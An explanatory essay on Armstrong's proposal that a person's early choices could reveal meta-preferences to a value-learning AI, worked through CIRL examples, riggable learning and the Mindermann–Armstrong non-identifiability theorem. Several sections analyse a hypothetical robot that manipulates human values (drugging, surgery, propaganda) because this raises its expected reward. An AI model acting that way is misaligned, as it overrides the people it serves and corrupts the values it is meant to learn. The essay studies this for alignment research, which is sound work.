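# Revealed meta-preferences: can a person's choices about which values to hold inform an AI that is learning them?

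## What does it mean to reveal a preference about one's own preferences?

A revealed meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences that a person shows through their actions. The idea comes from research on AI systems that learn what people value by watching what they do. A capable enough system of this kind could also change what people value, and their behaviour would then be evidence of the new values. In January 2018 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, suggested at the end of a blog post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, that a person's earlier actions might settle which values the system should serve.

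People also reveal preferences about their own preferences when no AI is involved. Suppose a smoker on the way to a party hands their cigarettes to a friend who is staying at home. At eight o'clock, the smoker wants an evening without smoking, but knows that by ten, after two drinks, they will want a cigarette. They give the packet away because they expect this craving and think their eight o'clock preference should decide the evening.

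Someone who watched only from ten onward would see the smoker asking for a cigarette and reasonably conclude that they want to smoke. The earlier handover suggests otherwise, though it isn't proof, since the friend may have run out of cigarettes or the smoker's coat may have no pockets. But an observer who knows that the smoker expects a craving, and still sees them hand over the packet, has evidence that they don't want to give in to it, which watching only at ten o'clock could not provide.

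Decision theorists use the word "preference" to mean a ranking. In the chapter *Decision*, Richard Jeffrey ranks A above B when a person expects more utility if A is true than if B is true. This definition doesn't require the person to make a choice. Jeffrey's example is someone who prefers a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing they can't control the weather. So people can rank things they barely control, including their own future cravings.

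There are two usual ways to find out someone's ranking. Stated preferences are what people report when asked, and revealed preferences are what an observer infers from their actions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, criticize both. People often don't say what they really want. And inferring preferences from actions assumes that people decide rationally, even though supposedly irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented can shift what they pick.

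A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may change. The classic source is a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. According to Pomona College's course notes on the paper, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt adds the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. This doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. The smoker's case is nearly the reverse, because giving away the packet doesn't remove the craving but does keep the smoker from acting on it.

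Armstrong's earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, lists several such cases: people with prejudices they would rather not have, young people who don't want the preferences they should expect to hold in old age, and addicts who prefer to continue but who, before the addiction, would have preferred never to start, with both preferences expressed by word or deed. He wanted an AI to model meta-preferences explicitly and follow them, but he noted that if the AI asks people what they endorse, its choice of questions can influence their answers. This is partly why meta-preferences that people show through their conduct, without being asked, look attractive.

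### Learning what to aim for

Many AI systems act to score well on a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Writing this rule by hand is risky. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), open with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and daughter when the wish was granted. In reward learning, the AI instead infers the reward function from human behaviour and then acts to score well on the inferred function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also separates these steps, first learning the reward function from user feedback and then training an agent on it.

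Behaviour is evidence about what people want only when combined with an assumption about how they turn wants into actions. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes as people taking higher-value actions with higher probability. In the common mathematical form, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, so the best action is the most likely and slightly worse ones still happen fairly often.

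The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from someone's behaviour which reward function would make that behaviour optimal, or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raised two objections to using it to give robots the right goals. The first is that a robot that watches people fetch coffee in the morning should learn that they want coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the human's reward the robot's goal. The second, deeper objection is that inverse reinforcement learning leaves no room for teaching. A person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher, because a good one would slow down, explain things and show where the spare beans are.

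Their remedy, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot on the same side. Before play begins, a starting state of the world, s, and a value of θ, the parameter that determines what the human cares about, are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each possible value was beforehand. At every step, both see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously, the human a_H and the robot a_R. They then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and each sees what the other did. The world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

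The robot is therefore trying to maximise a score it cannot see. What it has instead is a belief, meaning a probability for each possible θ, which it revises whenever the human acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it needs little else. Call a full description of how an agent acts in every situation its policy; then there is always a best pair of policies, one for each player, that depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief. (The human's half depends on θ too, of course.)

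### Two staples

They illustrate the belief with a small example in which the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends.

At the start the robot considers every θ equally likely, so the average is 1/2. At that value 90 of one item would be worth 45 and 50 of each would be worth 50, so without more information the robot would make 50 of each. Now suppose the robot knows that the human will make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is higher. When the human makes two staples, the robot discards every θ from 1/3 upward and treats the remaining values as equally likely, which lowers the average to 1/6. Ninety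 staples are now worth an estimated 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples.

The human can also use the first move to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a human who considers only the immediate score makes two staples. But a robot that expects this behavior will infer only that θ is below 1/2, estimate it at the average of 1/4, and make 90 staples, which this human values at 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot infers from that choice that θ is in this range.

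Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same advantage in a simulated navigation task. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, the robot estimated the reward better when simulated humans chose routes to teach it than when they only tried to maximize reward. So CIRL already includes actions taken partly to inform the robot, which Armstrong would later want. In the office example, though, the human's action informs the robot about paperclips. To reveal a meta-preference, it would have to inform the robot about the human's own values and which version of them to trust.

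### What Armstrong disputed

Armstrong objects that CIRL rests on two untrue assumptions. The first is that the human knows θ, and the second is that the human is either perfectly rational or noisily rational in a specific way.

The words "in a specific way" matter because the robot's conclusion can depend largely on what it assumes about the human beforehand. Suppose that, in the office example, θ is either 1/4 or 3/4, with even odds, and the human makes two staples, worth 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The robot uses the exponential rule, with a multiplier on the values that sets how reliable it takes the human to be. With the multiplier at 1, the robot's confidence that θ is 1/4 rises from 50 to 73 per cent. With the multiplier at 3, the same choice by the human raises it to 95 per cent. At 0, where the robot regards the human's choices as pure chance, it stays at 50. Real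 people also depart from rationality in ways that aren't just random. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from the fact that human planning goes wrong systematically, and a model that allows only for random slips will treat a systematic error as a preference.

This second assumption has since become easier to relax. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), published a few months after Armstrong's post, presents a faster way to solve CIRL games that no longer needs a perfectly rational human. In the larger games that could then be solved, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted the human's actions as teaching. But the method relies on the human having full information, including θ, so it does not relax the first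 assumption.

The smoker is hard to fit to the first assumption. CIRL draws θ once and never changes it, so it is unclear whether the smoker's θ is the set of values from eight o'clock or the set from ten. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that CIRL might be unable to represent manipulation, for a related reason. Both players can see the state s, but the robot can't see θ, so s doesn't include the human's mind, and no action in the game can change what is in it. Modeling manipulation properly would require adding a hidden state for the human and a rule for how actions change it. That seems right. Armstrong avoids these additions by writing the change into the human's policy, so that the human behaves differently after certain events.

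Another commenter considered both failings minor, asking how anyone could expect the AI to figure out what a person wants if that person is irrational or can't figure it out themselves. Armstrong answered that he saw the issue as "a fundamental problem". His argument is stronger, at least in the smoker's case, because the smoker knows about both wants and knows which one should take priority. CIRL represents only a single set of values for the human, so it can't capture the rest of what the smoker knows.

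### The paragraph itself

The post, dated 5 January 2018, gives the robot one extra option, a manipulative action written a′. Armstrong's examples include drugging the human, brain surgery and effective propaganda. If the robot's first action is a′, the human pursues altered values, θ′, from then on; otherwise the human pursues θ. Armstrong calls this two-branch behaviour a compound policy, and most of the post is about why the robot cannot tell from it which values are really the human's.

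In the closing paragraph, headed "Revealed meta-preferences", Armstrong notes that he has left out the human's first action, which the compound policy does not specify. He writes that it "might be possible" for the robot to use this action to help decide between θ and θ′. This would require the human to be aware that the robot might manipulate them and to "have enough bandwidth to communicate their preferences of θ over θ′". He says he will try to return to the issue in future posts.

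He gives no example of such an action and doesn't explain how the robot should interpret one. He also doesn't argue that the human's choice should bind the robot. He writes as if the human would choose θ, the values they started with, but some people would welcome a change. A smoker offered a safe drug that abolished the craving might well choose θ′.

The party smoker easily meets both of Armstrong's requirements, since the smoker foresees the craving and can communicate enough by giving away one packet. In the game, Armstrong stipulates that nothing earns any reward in the opening state and that neither player's action affects the next state, so the human's first move forfeits no reward and changes nothing in the world. At most, it can help the robot learn whose values it should be working for. Giving away the packet keeps the smoker from smoking, but the human's first move comes too late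 to prevent manipulation, because the players move simultaneously and the robot has already committed to a′, or to leaving the human alone, by the time it sees what the human did.

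## Why can't later behaviour show which values are the person's own?

By the time the robot has to serve anyone, the person is acting steadily on some set of values. These might be θ, the values the person came with, or θ′, the values they hold because of something the robot did. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong gives the robot nearly complete knowledge of the person's behaviour, but the robot still can't tell which set the person is acting on.

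### The switch

The game always begins in the same state, s₀, where no action earns reward or affects what comes next. This setup isolates the manipulation. In an ordinary CIRL game, the robot's first action can matter because it earns reward, changes the world, or gives the human information. Armstrong's s₀ rules out the first two, and the robot has no private information to pass on, so with an ordinary CIRL human its first action would make no difference.

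It makes a difference here because one of the available actions is a′. Write π for the best policy for someone with values θ, and π′ for the best policy for someone with values θ′. Let I′ equal 1 if the robot opened with a′ and 0 if it did anything else. The human then follows the compound policy

(1 − I′)π + I′π′.

Because I′ is always 0 or 1, the formula switches between two policies rather than blending them. CIRL allows a policy to depend on everything that has happened so far, including the robot's opening move, so the formula describes a legitimate policy. Armstrong lets θ′ depend on θ or be unrelated to it. He assumes that the robot starts out knowing neither θ nor θ′ but understands the human well enough to predict the switch.

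Armstrong gives no numbers, but the office-supply game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can provide some. Suppose θ is 0.4, so that a staple is worth 0.6 to the human and a paperclip 0.4, and a′ changes this to θ′ = 1, where a paperclip is worth 1 and a staple nothing. The human makes staples without a′ and paperclips after it. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. By the starting values, its best batch is 90 staples, worth 54. By the altered values, its best batch is 90 paperclips, worth 90, but those paperclips are worth only 36 by the starting values.

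### Broken, or just different?

Most people will think that this person wants staples and that a′ broke something. Armstrong can express that with a planner, the map from a reward function to behaviour. On this account, the reward is R(·; θ) throughout, but the planner is faulty, so the person pursues the reward competently until the robot takes a′ and then makes paperclips regardless of the reward. A robot that accepted this account would leave the person alone, since 54 is greater than 36.

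The robot has to assume which preference is the mistake. It can predict that the person will favour staples in one case and paperclips in the other, but these predictions don't show which is mistaken. Armstrong objects to fixing this with a rule that a′ is manipulative, because a robot that could identify all its manipulative actions would not have had a problem in the first place.

In an appendix to their paper on Occam's razor, Mindermann and Armstrong propose that a robot's action overrides the human's reward function when it puts the human in a situation where their behaviour scores badly by that function. This definition works well once the reward is known. If θ is the reward, the human loses 0.2 of reward on every item they make under a′, so a′ is the override. But if θ′ is the reward, the human loses 1 on every item when left alone, so leaving them alone is the override. Mindermann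 and Armstrong concede that the definition has no natural zero point, so failing to make somebody perfectly rational also counts as an override.

Suppose the robot instead takes people's current aims at face value. A CIRL reward depends only on the present state and actions, not on what the robot did earlier, so no single θ will generally produce both halves of the behaviour. The robot therefore treats the human's current values as the human's reward, and its own first action determines what those values are. It expects to score 54 without a′ and 90 with it, so it takes a′. Such a learning process is riggable, meaning that the learner can change its expected conclusion through its own actions.

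### A reward with a memory

A more ingenious option is to let the reward depend on the whole history of play. Then one set of values, θ″, covers both cases:

R(·; θ″) = (1 − I′)R(·; θ) + I′R(·; θ′).

Someone with reward θ″ wants what θ recommends if the robot never took a′, and what θ′ recommends if it did. They never make a mistake. The robot also appears to be learning their values rather than choosing them, because they had θ″ from the start.

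Armstrong has three objections. The simplest is that the account is false, because the human knows θ, not θ″. Someone who likes staples does not privately believe that paperclips would be better if they had brain surgery. Second, he thinks the robot is only technically innocent, because it still compares 54 with 90 and still starts with a′, whatever we call the thing it maximises. The third objection concerns the scale of the two halves, and it leads to a possible repair.

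In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong worried that if someone asked for heroin after a forced injection, a robot that models people as perfectly rational would conclude that they like heroin when forced to take it. Two other alignment researchers, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, disagreed in the comments. They argued that a sensibly built robot treats a person's values as settled before it acts, so it has nothing to gain by tampering with what the person later says.

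In Taylor's example, the robot assigns a 40 per cent probability to a person liking heroin. A dose is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't. The robot also assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they are drugged. Giving the dose then has an expected value of −1 and provides no information the robot couldn't get by asking, so the robot doesn't give it.

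Armstrong responded by letting the robot predict what heroin does. Taylor's robot behaves well partly because it wrongly expects that a drugged person will probably still say they dislike heroin. If the person did ask for more, the robot's confidence that they had liked heroin all along would rise from 40 to 73 per cent. A robot that foresees this request and must explain it as rational needs a reward in which heroin is good provided that somebody forces it on the person. That reward is θ″. Christiano's requirement that values be fixed in advance doesn't exclude θ″, which is also fixed in advance. The requirement protects people only if the robot has already identified the fixed values as θ.

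### Making the halves equal

If you multiply every reward by the same positive number, or add the same constant to each, the best policy stays the same. Mindermann and Armstrong regard this freedom as harmless in ordinary cases, since it leaves the person's ranking of outcomes alone. With θ″ it does harm. For any positive c and c′, and any d and d′, the compound policy is also the best policy for

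(1 − I′)[c·R(·; θ) + d] + I′[c′·R(·; θ′) + d′].

The robot's first move determines which half the human is in, so the human only compares options within that half, while the robot compares the two halves with each other. If the part that belongs to θ′ is scaled by 0.5, 90 paperclips are worth 45 instead of 90, and the robot prefers to leave the human alone with their staples. The human behaves identically under both scalings, so whether the robot manipulates them depends on which scaling it thought more likely before the game began.

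Armstrong sees that this weakness might be useful. If the designers are free to choose the scaling, they could choose one that removes the robot's incentive to take a′. For example, if they divide the θ half by 54 and the θ′ half by 90, the best the robot can do is 1 either way. He compares this with "indifference" methods, which try to make an AI neutral about some event so that it has no incentive to bring the event about. But an indifferent robot will still take a′ for any small side benefit, and s₀ has no such benefits only because Armstrong assumes there are none.

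The repair stalls earlier than that, though. Somebody has to tell the robot that θ″ has two halves and that they join at a′. Armstrong shows why the algebra won't do this, by defining a mirror image of the compound reward:

R(·; θ‴) = I′R(·; θ) + (1 − I′)R(·; θ′).

This one follows θ′ if the robot leaves the human alone and θ if it takes a′. Here are the four rewards side by side.

| Values | If the robot doesn't take a′ | If the robot takes a′ |
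|---|---|---|
| θ | R(·; θ) | R(·; θ) |
| θ′ | R(·; θ′) | R(·; θ′) |
| θ″ (compound) | R(·; θ) | R(·; θ′) |
| θ‴ (mirror) | R(·; θ′) | R(·; θ) |

Now take θ″ and θ‴ as the basic rewards and build the others out of them:

R(·; θ) = (1 − I′)R(·; θ″) + I′R(·; θ‴)

R(·; θ′) = I′R(·; θ″) + (1 − I′)R(·; θ‴).

Substituting the definitions confirms the line for θ. Every term containing R(·; θ′) has the factor I′(1 − I′), which is always 0 because I′ is always 0 or 1. The remaining terms are (1 − I′)²R(·; θ) + I′²R(·; θ). Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so they add up to R(·; θ). If we start from the other pair, then, the ordinary liking for staples is the reward that switches at a′, so whether a reward is "compound" depends on how someone chose to write it down.

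Armstrong likens this to a puzzle about induction. Call something "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until then and green afterwards. Grue sounds artificial, but someone who grew up with the words grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue until the date, then bleen".

θ″ depends on the robot's opening move and θ doesn't, but a robot can't use this difference as a test for manipulation, because many healthy preferences depend on what has happened. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong mentions wanting to eat when hungry. One can describe this as a taste for food that comes and goes with hunger, or as one constant preference for eating when hungry. If a robot treated hunger as a boundary between two sets of preferences and equalised their value, it would become indifferent to whether people were hungry.

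Armstrong also doubts that the robot should prefer whichever reward is simplest. A person whom the robot keeps injecting with heroin behaves rather like a device for stimulating opioid receptors, which is far simpler to describe than the person was before. A preference for simplicity could therefore lead the robot to favour the injections.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* examines that doubt about simplicity. It assumes that the robot knows the environment and the human's policy, so the robot can already predict what the person would do in every possible situation. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with that policy if p applied to R gives exactly that behaviour. The robot still has to determine which compatible pair is the right one.

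Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it is given. So without further assumptions, even a person's complete behaviour rules out no reward function.

The staple-maker example illustrates this if we simplify it so that the human makes one item at a time, either a staple or a paperclip. The human's policy is to make a staple without a′ and a paperclip after it. Five explanations of that policy follow. The middle three are the pairs that Mindermann and Armstrong call degenerate.

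| Reward | Planner | What a robot serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a staple, 0 for a paperclip, in both cases | Gets the most reward, except that a′ forces it to make paperclips | Leave the human alone |
| 0 for everything | Outputs this policy whatever the reward is | Anything at all |
| 1 for the item the policy makes in that case, 0 for the other | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep the human doing what they already do, with or without a′ |
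| −1 for the item the policy makes in that case, 0 for the other | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Get the human to make the other item |
| −1 for a staple, 0 for a paperclip, in both cases | The planner from the top row, but treating every reward as its negative | Take a′, because it puts a stop to the staples |

Multiplying the θ half of Armstrong's compound reward by 5 and subtracting 2 turns 0.6 into 1 and 0.4 into 0, which gives the reward in the greedy row. So in this small example, the flattering story in which manipulated people are rational throughout is one of the degenerate ones, and it fits because its author copied the behaviour into the reward.

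Economists know a version of the same trick. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that you can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, and that this estimate fits the observed choices perfectly while differing from the true reward. In that setting, if you already know how the person plans, watching them in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant. More environments wouldn't solve Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, because their robot knows at the start what the person would do in all of them but doesn't know how the person plans.

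They also work out how much regret this ignorance can cause, where regret is the gap between what the robot achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the robot does, some compatible reward makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

### Would the simplest explanation do?

Results of this kind often fail once you prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones, but Mindermann and Armstrong's main claim is that theirs still holds. Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing.

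None of the degenerate pairs can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits the person, because adding a few lines to a program for the simplest pair gives a program for any of them. The added lines apply the simplest pair's planner to its reward, which yields the policy, and then build a degenerate pair from that policy. For instance, the new planner might output the policy whatever the reward, or the new reward might give 1 for doing what the policy does.

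Negating both the reward and the planner adds even less complexity, and the predicted behaviour stays the same because the two changes cancel. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to favour the explanation that a person wants staples over the explanation that they hate staples and consistently fail to avoid them.

The argument is weaker for the remaining claim, that the sensible explanation is more complex than its degenerate rivals. Mindermann and Armstrong offer this as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation must contain a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that cultures and individuals disagree about which choices are rational, and that centuries of trying have produced no simple recipe for inferring what people want from what they do. These points suggest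 that the sensible explanation is complicated, but they don't show that a shorter one would generate the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and if people really do produce it by pursuing wants with a faulty planner, the sensible explanation might be the shortest one.

Even if the sensible pair is simpler, the negated pair is only a few symbols longer. If the two minus signs add ten bits, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability, the negated pair starts with about a thousandth of the sensible pair's weight. Further observations never change that ratio, because both pairs make the same predictions. In a different programming language, the negated pair might even be the simpler one. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics. A theory in which tiny angels push every particle exactly where general relativity would send it also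 keeps its share of probability forever, but this doesn't matter because the theory predicts equally well. The choice between sets of preferences does matter, because an AI that maximises one set acts very differently from an AI that maximises another, even when both sets predict the same human behaviour.

Even a small remaining probability can be dangerous, because the robot can act on it. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine a robot that gives the memory-dependent reward only a small chance, ε, of being correct. In the office game, turning the person into a paperclip enthusiast raises the robot's expected reward only if ε × 90 + (1 − ε) × 36 is more than 54, that is, if ε is above one third. But if the robot can choose which values to instil, it can make the person care only about staples, θ′ = 0. The person was already making 90 staples and would keep doing so, but those staples would now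 be worth 90 by the new values and still 54 by the old ones. Manipulation therefore raises the expected reward for any ε above zero.

Human imperfection does not help either. People pursue their own values badly, so a robot that knew those values exactly could still gain by taking over their behaviour and making them pursue those values well.

People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share premises that did not come from observation, which the two call normative assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still cites the result as a reason why methods that use only behaviour need strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

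It is less clear how many such assumptions a robot would need. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong insists that the theorem is neither irrelevant nor a proof that we can never know what anybody wants. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples ("this case of anchoring is a bias", "people are at least weakly rational") are enough, because they let an algorithm properly use psychology papers and novels, which it could previously treat only as more human behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, wants and biases share so much machinery in the brain that a handful of examples can't separate them, even with a cleverer algorithm. He thinks the anchoring bias, for example, is formally very close to a taste. Manipulated values look like a hard case in either scenario, because a label would have to specify whether θ′ counts as a want, and a good manipulator leaves behind something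 that works exactly like one.

### People who are still finding out

The commenter who thought that CIRL couldn't represent manipulation wanted to give the human a hidden state, s_H, that actions could change.

That would be an improvement. The robot could keep θ₀, the person's values at the start, in s_H and predict that a′ will turn them into different values, θ₁. It would no longer make Taylor's mistake about heroin. But the designers would still have to choose whether the robot maximises R(·; θ₀) or R(·; θ₁), and a more accurate model of the mind doesn't determine which they should choose.

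*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the model in another way, by letting the human's θ differ from one round to the next. It gives efficient algorithms with which the human and assistant learn to do nearly as well as about 63 per cent of the best joint strategy's score. However, the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect it. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences may respond to earlier rounds. These limits concern preferences that an adversary picks, and a real person is probably not that unhelpful, but a manipulable person's preferences can also respond to what the assistant did in earlier rounds.

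*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) more directly answers Armstrong's complaint that people don't know their own θ. In its example, a person tries thrillers, comedies and documentaries before discovering that they like thrillers best, while a recommendation system tries to work out their taste from what they watch. The person has one true reward function and learns about it by acting, but the system sees only the actions, not the rewards.

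What the system can recover depends on how the person learns. If we know only that their average shortfall against the best choice shrinks towards zero, the system can find the best choice with a crude rule, which is to assume that the person values whatever they did last. With this rule the system's total loss exceeds the person's own by at most 1. But it can't recover much else. Someone who picks the same film genre every evening may love it and dislike the others, or may not care which genre they watch. The system can recover more if the person chooses noisily, picking better options more often, and if their estimates converge on the truth. The person then sometimes picks inferior options, and how often they pick each one shows how much they value it.

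Abdel Sadek and colleagues drop the assumption that people know what they want from the start, but they still assume that there is one reward to find and that the person gets closer to it over time. A manipulated person moves away from their own values instead. Suppose someone makes staples for a week and then, after a′, makes paperclips for the rest of the year. Their record looks like that of a learner who was wrong about staples and corrected the mistake, and a rule that relies on the latest action will settle on θ′ within one step. Similarly, a recommender's log would look the same whether the recommender had gradually led its user to like thrillers or the user had discovered them independently.

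Some errors never fade, and *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these can be impossible to detect from actions alone. Suppose one option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. A user recognises only one in five successes and mistakes four in five failures for successes. To this user the options seem to succeed 32 and 56 per cent of the time, so the user drifts towards the worse one. An unbiased user whose options really do succeed 32 and 56 per cent of the time will produce the same pattern of choices. An observer who sees only actions can do no better than chance at telling the two users apart, however long they watch.

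Biechy and colleagues do find a way to detect confirmation bias, where people discount bad news about options they already believe in. The observer makes an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user carries on. The test can fail for a fixed distortion, though, because a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success will give up just as an unbiased user does. The test also wouldn't help Armstrong's robot, which already knows what the person would do both after a′ and without it. The only behaviour it has not yet observed is the human's own first action, which the compound policy does not specify.

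## How could an earlier choice supply the missing information?

The compound policy leaves the human's first action open. In s₀ that action earns no reward and has no effect on what comes next, so someone who cares only about reward has no reason to prefer one first action to another.

This lets the human use the move as a signal. In the office-supply game, a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to teach the robot, but in s₀ the human can teach it without giving up any. The human's possible first actions are like two buttons, KEEP and CHANGE, whose only effect is to show the robot which one the human pressed.

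### What one press is worth

Armstrong gives no calculation, but a simple one shows how the inference could work. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 50 per cent each to the hypotheses that it should serve θ and that it should serve θ′. The human knows exactly what the robot could do to them. Someone who wants θ served takes the protective action, KEEP, with probability 0.95, and someone who wants θ′ served takes it by mistake with probability 0.05.

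KEEP is then 19 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. If the human presses KEEP, even odds become 19 to 1, and the robot is 95 per cent confident that it should serve θ. If the human presses CHANGE, its confidence falls to 5 per cent. Before the press, the robot lacked one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The press supplies only about 0.71 of that bit because the human might slip.

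This can be enough to change what the robot does. Take θ = 0.4 and θ′ = 1 again, and let the robot know both. Its three batches then have these expected values:

| Robot's batch | Before the press (50 per cent for θ) | After KEEP (95 per cent for θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 27 | 51.3 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 63 | 38.7 |

The robot would make paperclips before the human presses KEEP and staples afterwards. The margin is thin, because staples beat the mixed batch only when the robot is more than 92.6 per cent confident. If people pressed the wrong button one time in ten, the robot would be only 90 per cent confident after seeing KEEP, and it would make 50 of each. The table also compares the two sets of values on their original scales, which nothing in the human's behaviour justifies, but dividing each set by its best possible score (54 and 90) leads to the same two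 choices.

### Which values, not what they are

The robot may need to learn what θ is, what θ′ is, and which of them the person ranks higher. The buttons convey only the ranking, so the robot has to learn θ and θ′ some other way. Action a′ makes θ harder to learn, because the person then acts on θ′. KEEP then directs the robot to serve values that the person's behaviour no longer shows. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests learning from behaviour the AI can no longer influence, such as the person's conduct over the past year, which would help here. The AI would then be estimating the person's past reward function rather than their current one.

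Sometimes the ranking adds no information. A reward in CIRL scores states and actions, not the values a person holds. Someone who maximises R(·; θ) will therefore judge the two options by the batches they lead to, 54 against 36, and press KEEP. People with other values will do the same, since nothing scores better on θ than a robot that knows θ and serves it. A robot that knows it is dealing with such a person can predict the press and so learns nothing from it. Even if the robot is only 95 per cent sure beforehand that the person wants θ served, the press provides just 0.17 bits of information on average.

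The ranking adds the most information when someone would rather hold other values. An unwilling addict acts on a θ that ranks the drug highly, but would press CHANGE if θ′ were the same values without the craving. If the robot initially gave θ a probability of 95 per cent, that one press would lower it to 50 per cent. The robot could not have inferred this wish from θ, because the wish is about the addict's own mind, which CIRL's state does not include. Armstrong wrote only of people communicating a preference for θ over θ′, from which the robot usually learns least.

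### Before or after

CIRL's players move simultaneously, so pressing KEEP comes too late to stop a′. This doesn't matter for the robot's own batch, because the robot makes that batch later and can act on the press. But a′ also changes what the human makes.

Suppose the human makes two items after leaving s₀. Taking a′ replaces two staples with two paperclips, which lowers their value from 1.2 to 0.8 if the human wants θ served and raises it from 0 to 2 if the human wants θ′ served. At even odds, the robot expects 0.6 from leaving the human alone and 1.4 from a′. So it takes a′, sees KEEP, and makes 90 staples, even though the human no longer wants staples.

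If the human presses first and the robot's probability for θ is 95 per cent, leaving the human alone is worth 1.14 and a′ is worth 0.86, so the robot leaves them alone. Only the order of play has changed. A signal that arrives together with the robot's first action can guide later actions, but the human has to move first to prevent a′.

It is easy to define a game in which the human chooses before the robot's action matters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) has the human act first in every round while the robot watches and then responds. In the office example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's action in the opening round has no effect. Armstrong's opening state could be split into two halves in the same way, with a′ available only in the second.

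Getting this information from an earlier choice is harder outside a game. A commenter in the discussion *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* gives the general requirement that the values to be learned must not be causally downstream of the AI's actions, for instance because they are fixed before its first action. The reply is that this isn't easy to arrange and that most proposals for value learning violate it. For example, a household robot that asks its owner to press a button on Tuesday may already have influenced the owner's values by what it did on Monday.

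### The press is behaviour too

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, that for any reward and any behaviour some planner reconciles the two, also applies to the first move. Adding "press KEEP first" to the human's policy only makes the policy slightly longer. Three accounts fit the press: the human may want θ served and report this sincerely, may want θ′ served and always report the opposite of what they want, or may have no view and always press the button on the left.

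The earlier calculation seemed to avoid this problem only because it assumed a planner. The figures 0.95 and 0.05 are part of that planner, since they describe how likely a person with a given ranking is to press KEEP. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent confident that the human reports sincerely, and gives a 10 per cent chance to a contrary human for whom the two figures are reversed. One press of KEEP then brings its confidence in θ to 86 per cent, not 95. Further presses raise it slightly but never past 90, because a sincere human who wants θ served and a contrary one who wants θ′ served press KEEP equally often. In the office game, 90 per cent isn't enough for the robot to make only staples, so it would keep making mixed batches however often the human pressed.

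The signal therefore works only if the robot also makes the normative assumption that it should read this action as a sincere report. That assumption is modest compared with what the robot would need to interpret later behaviour. Someone has to specify how to read one action in one situation, but they don't have to list biases or decide when anchoring is an error. This is probably the best thing about Armstrong's idea.

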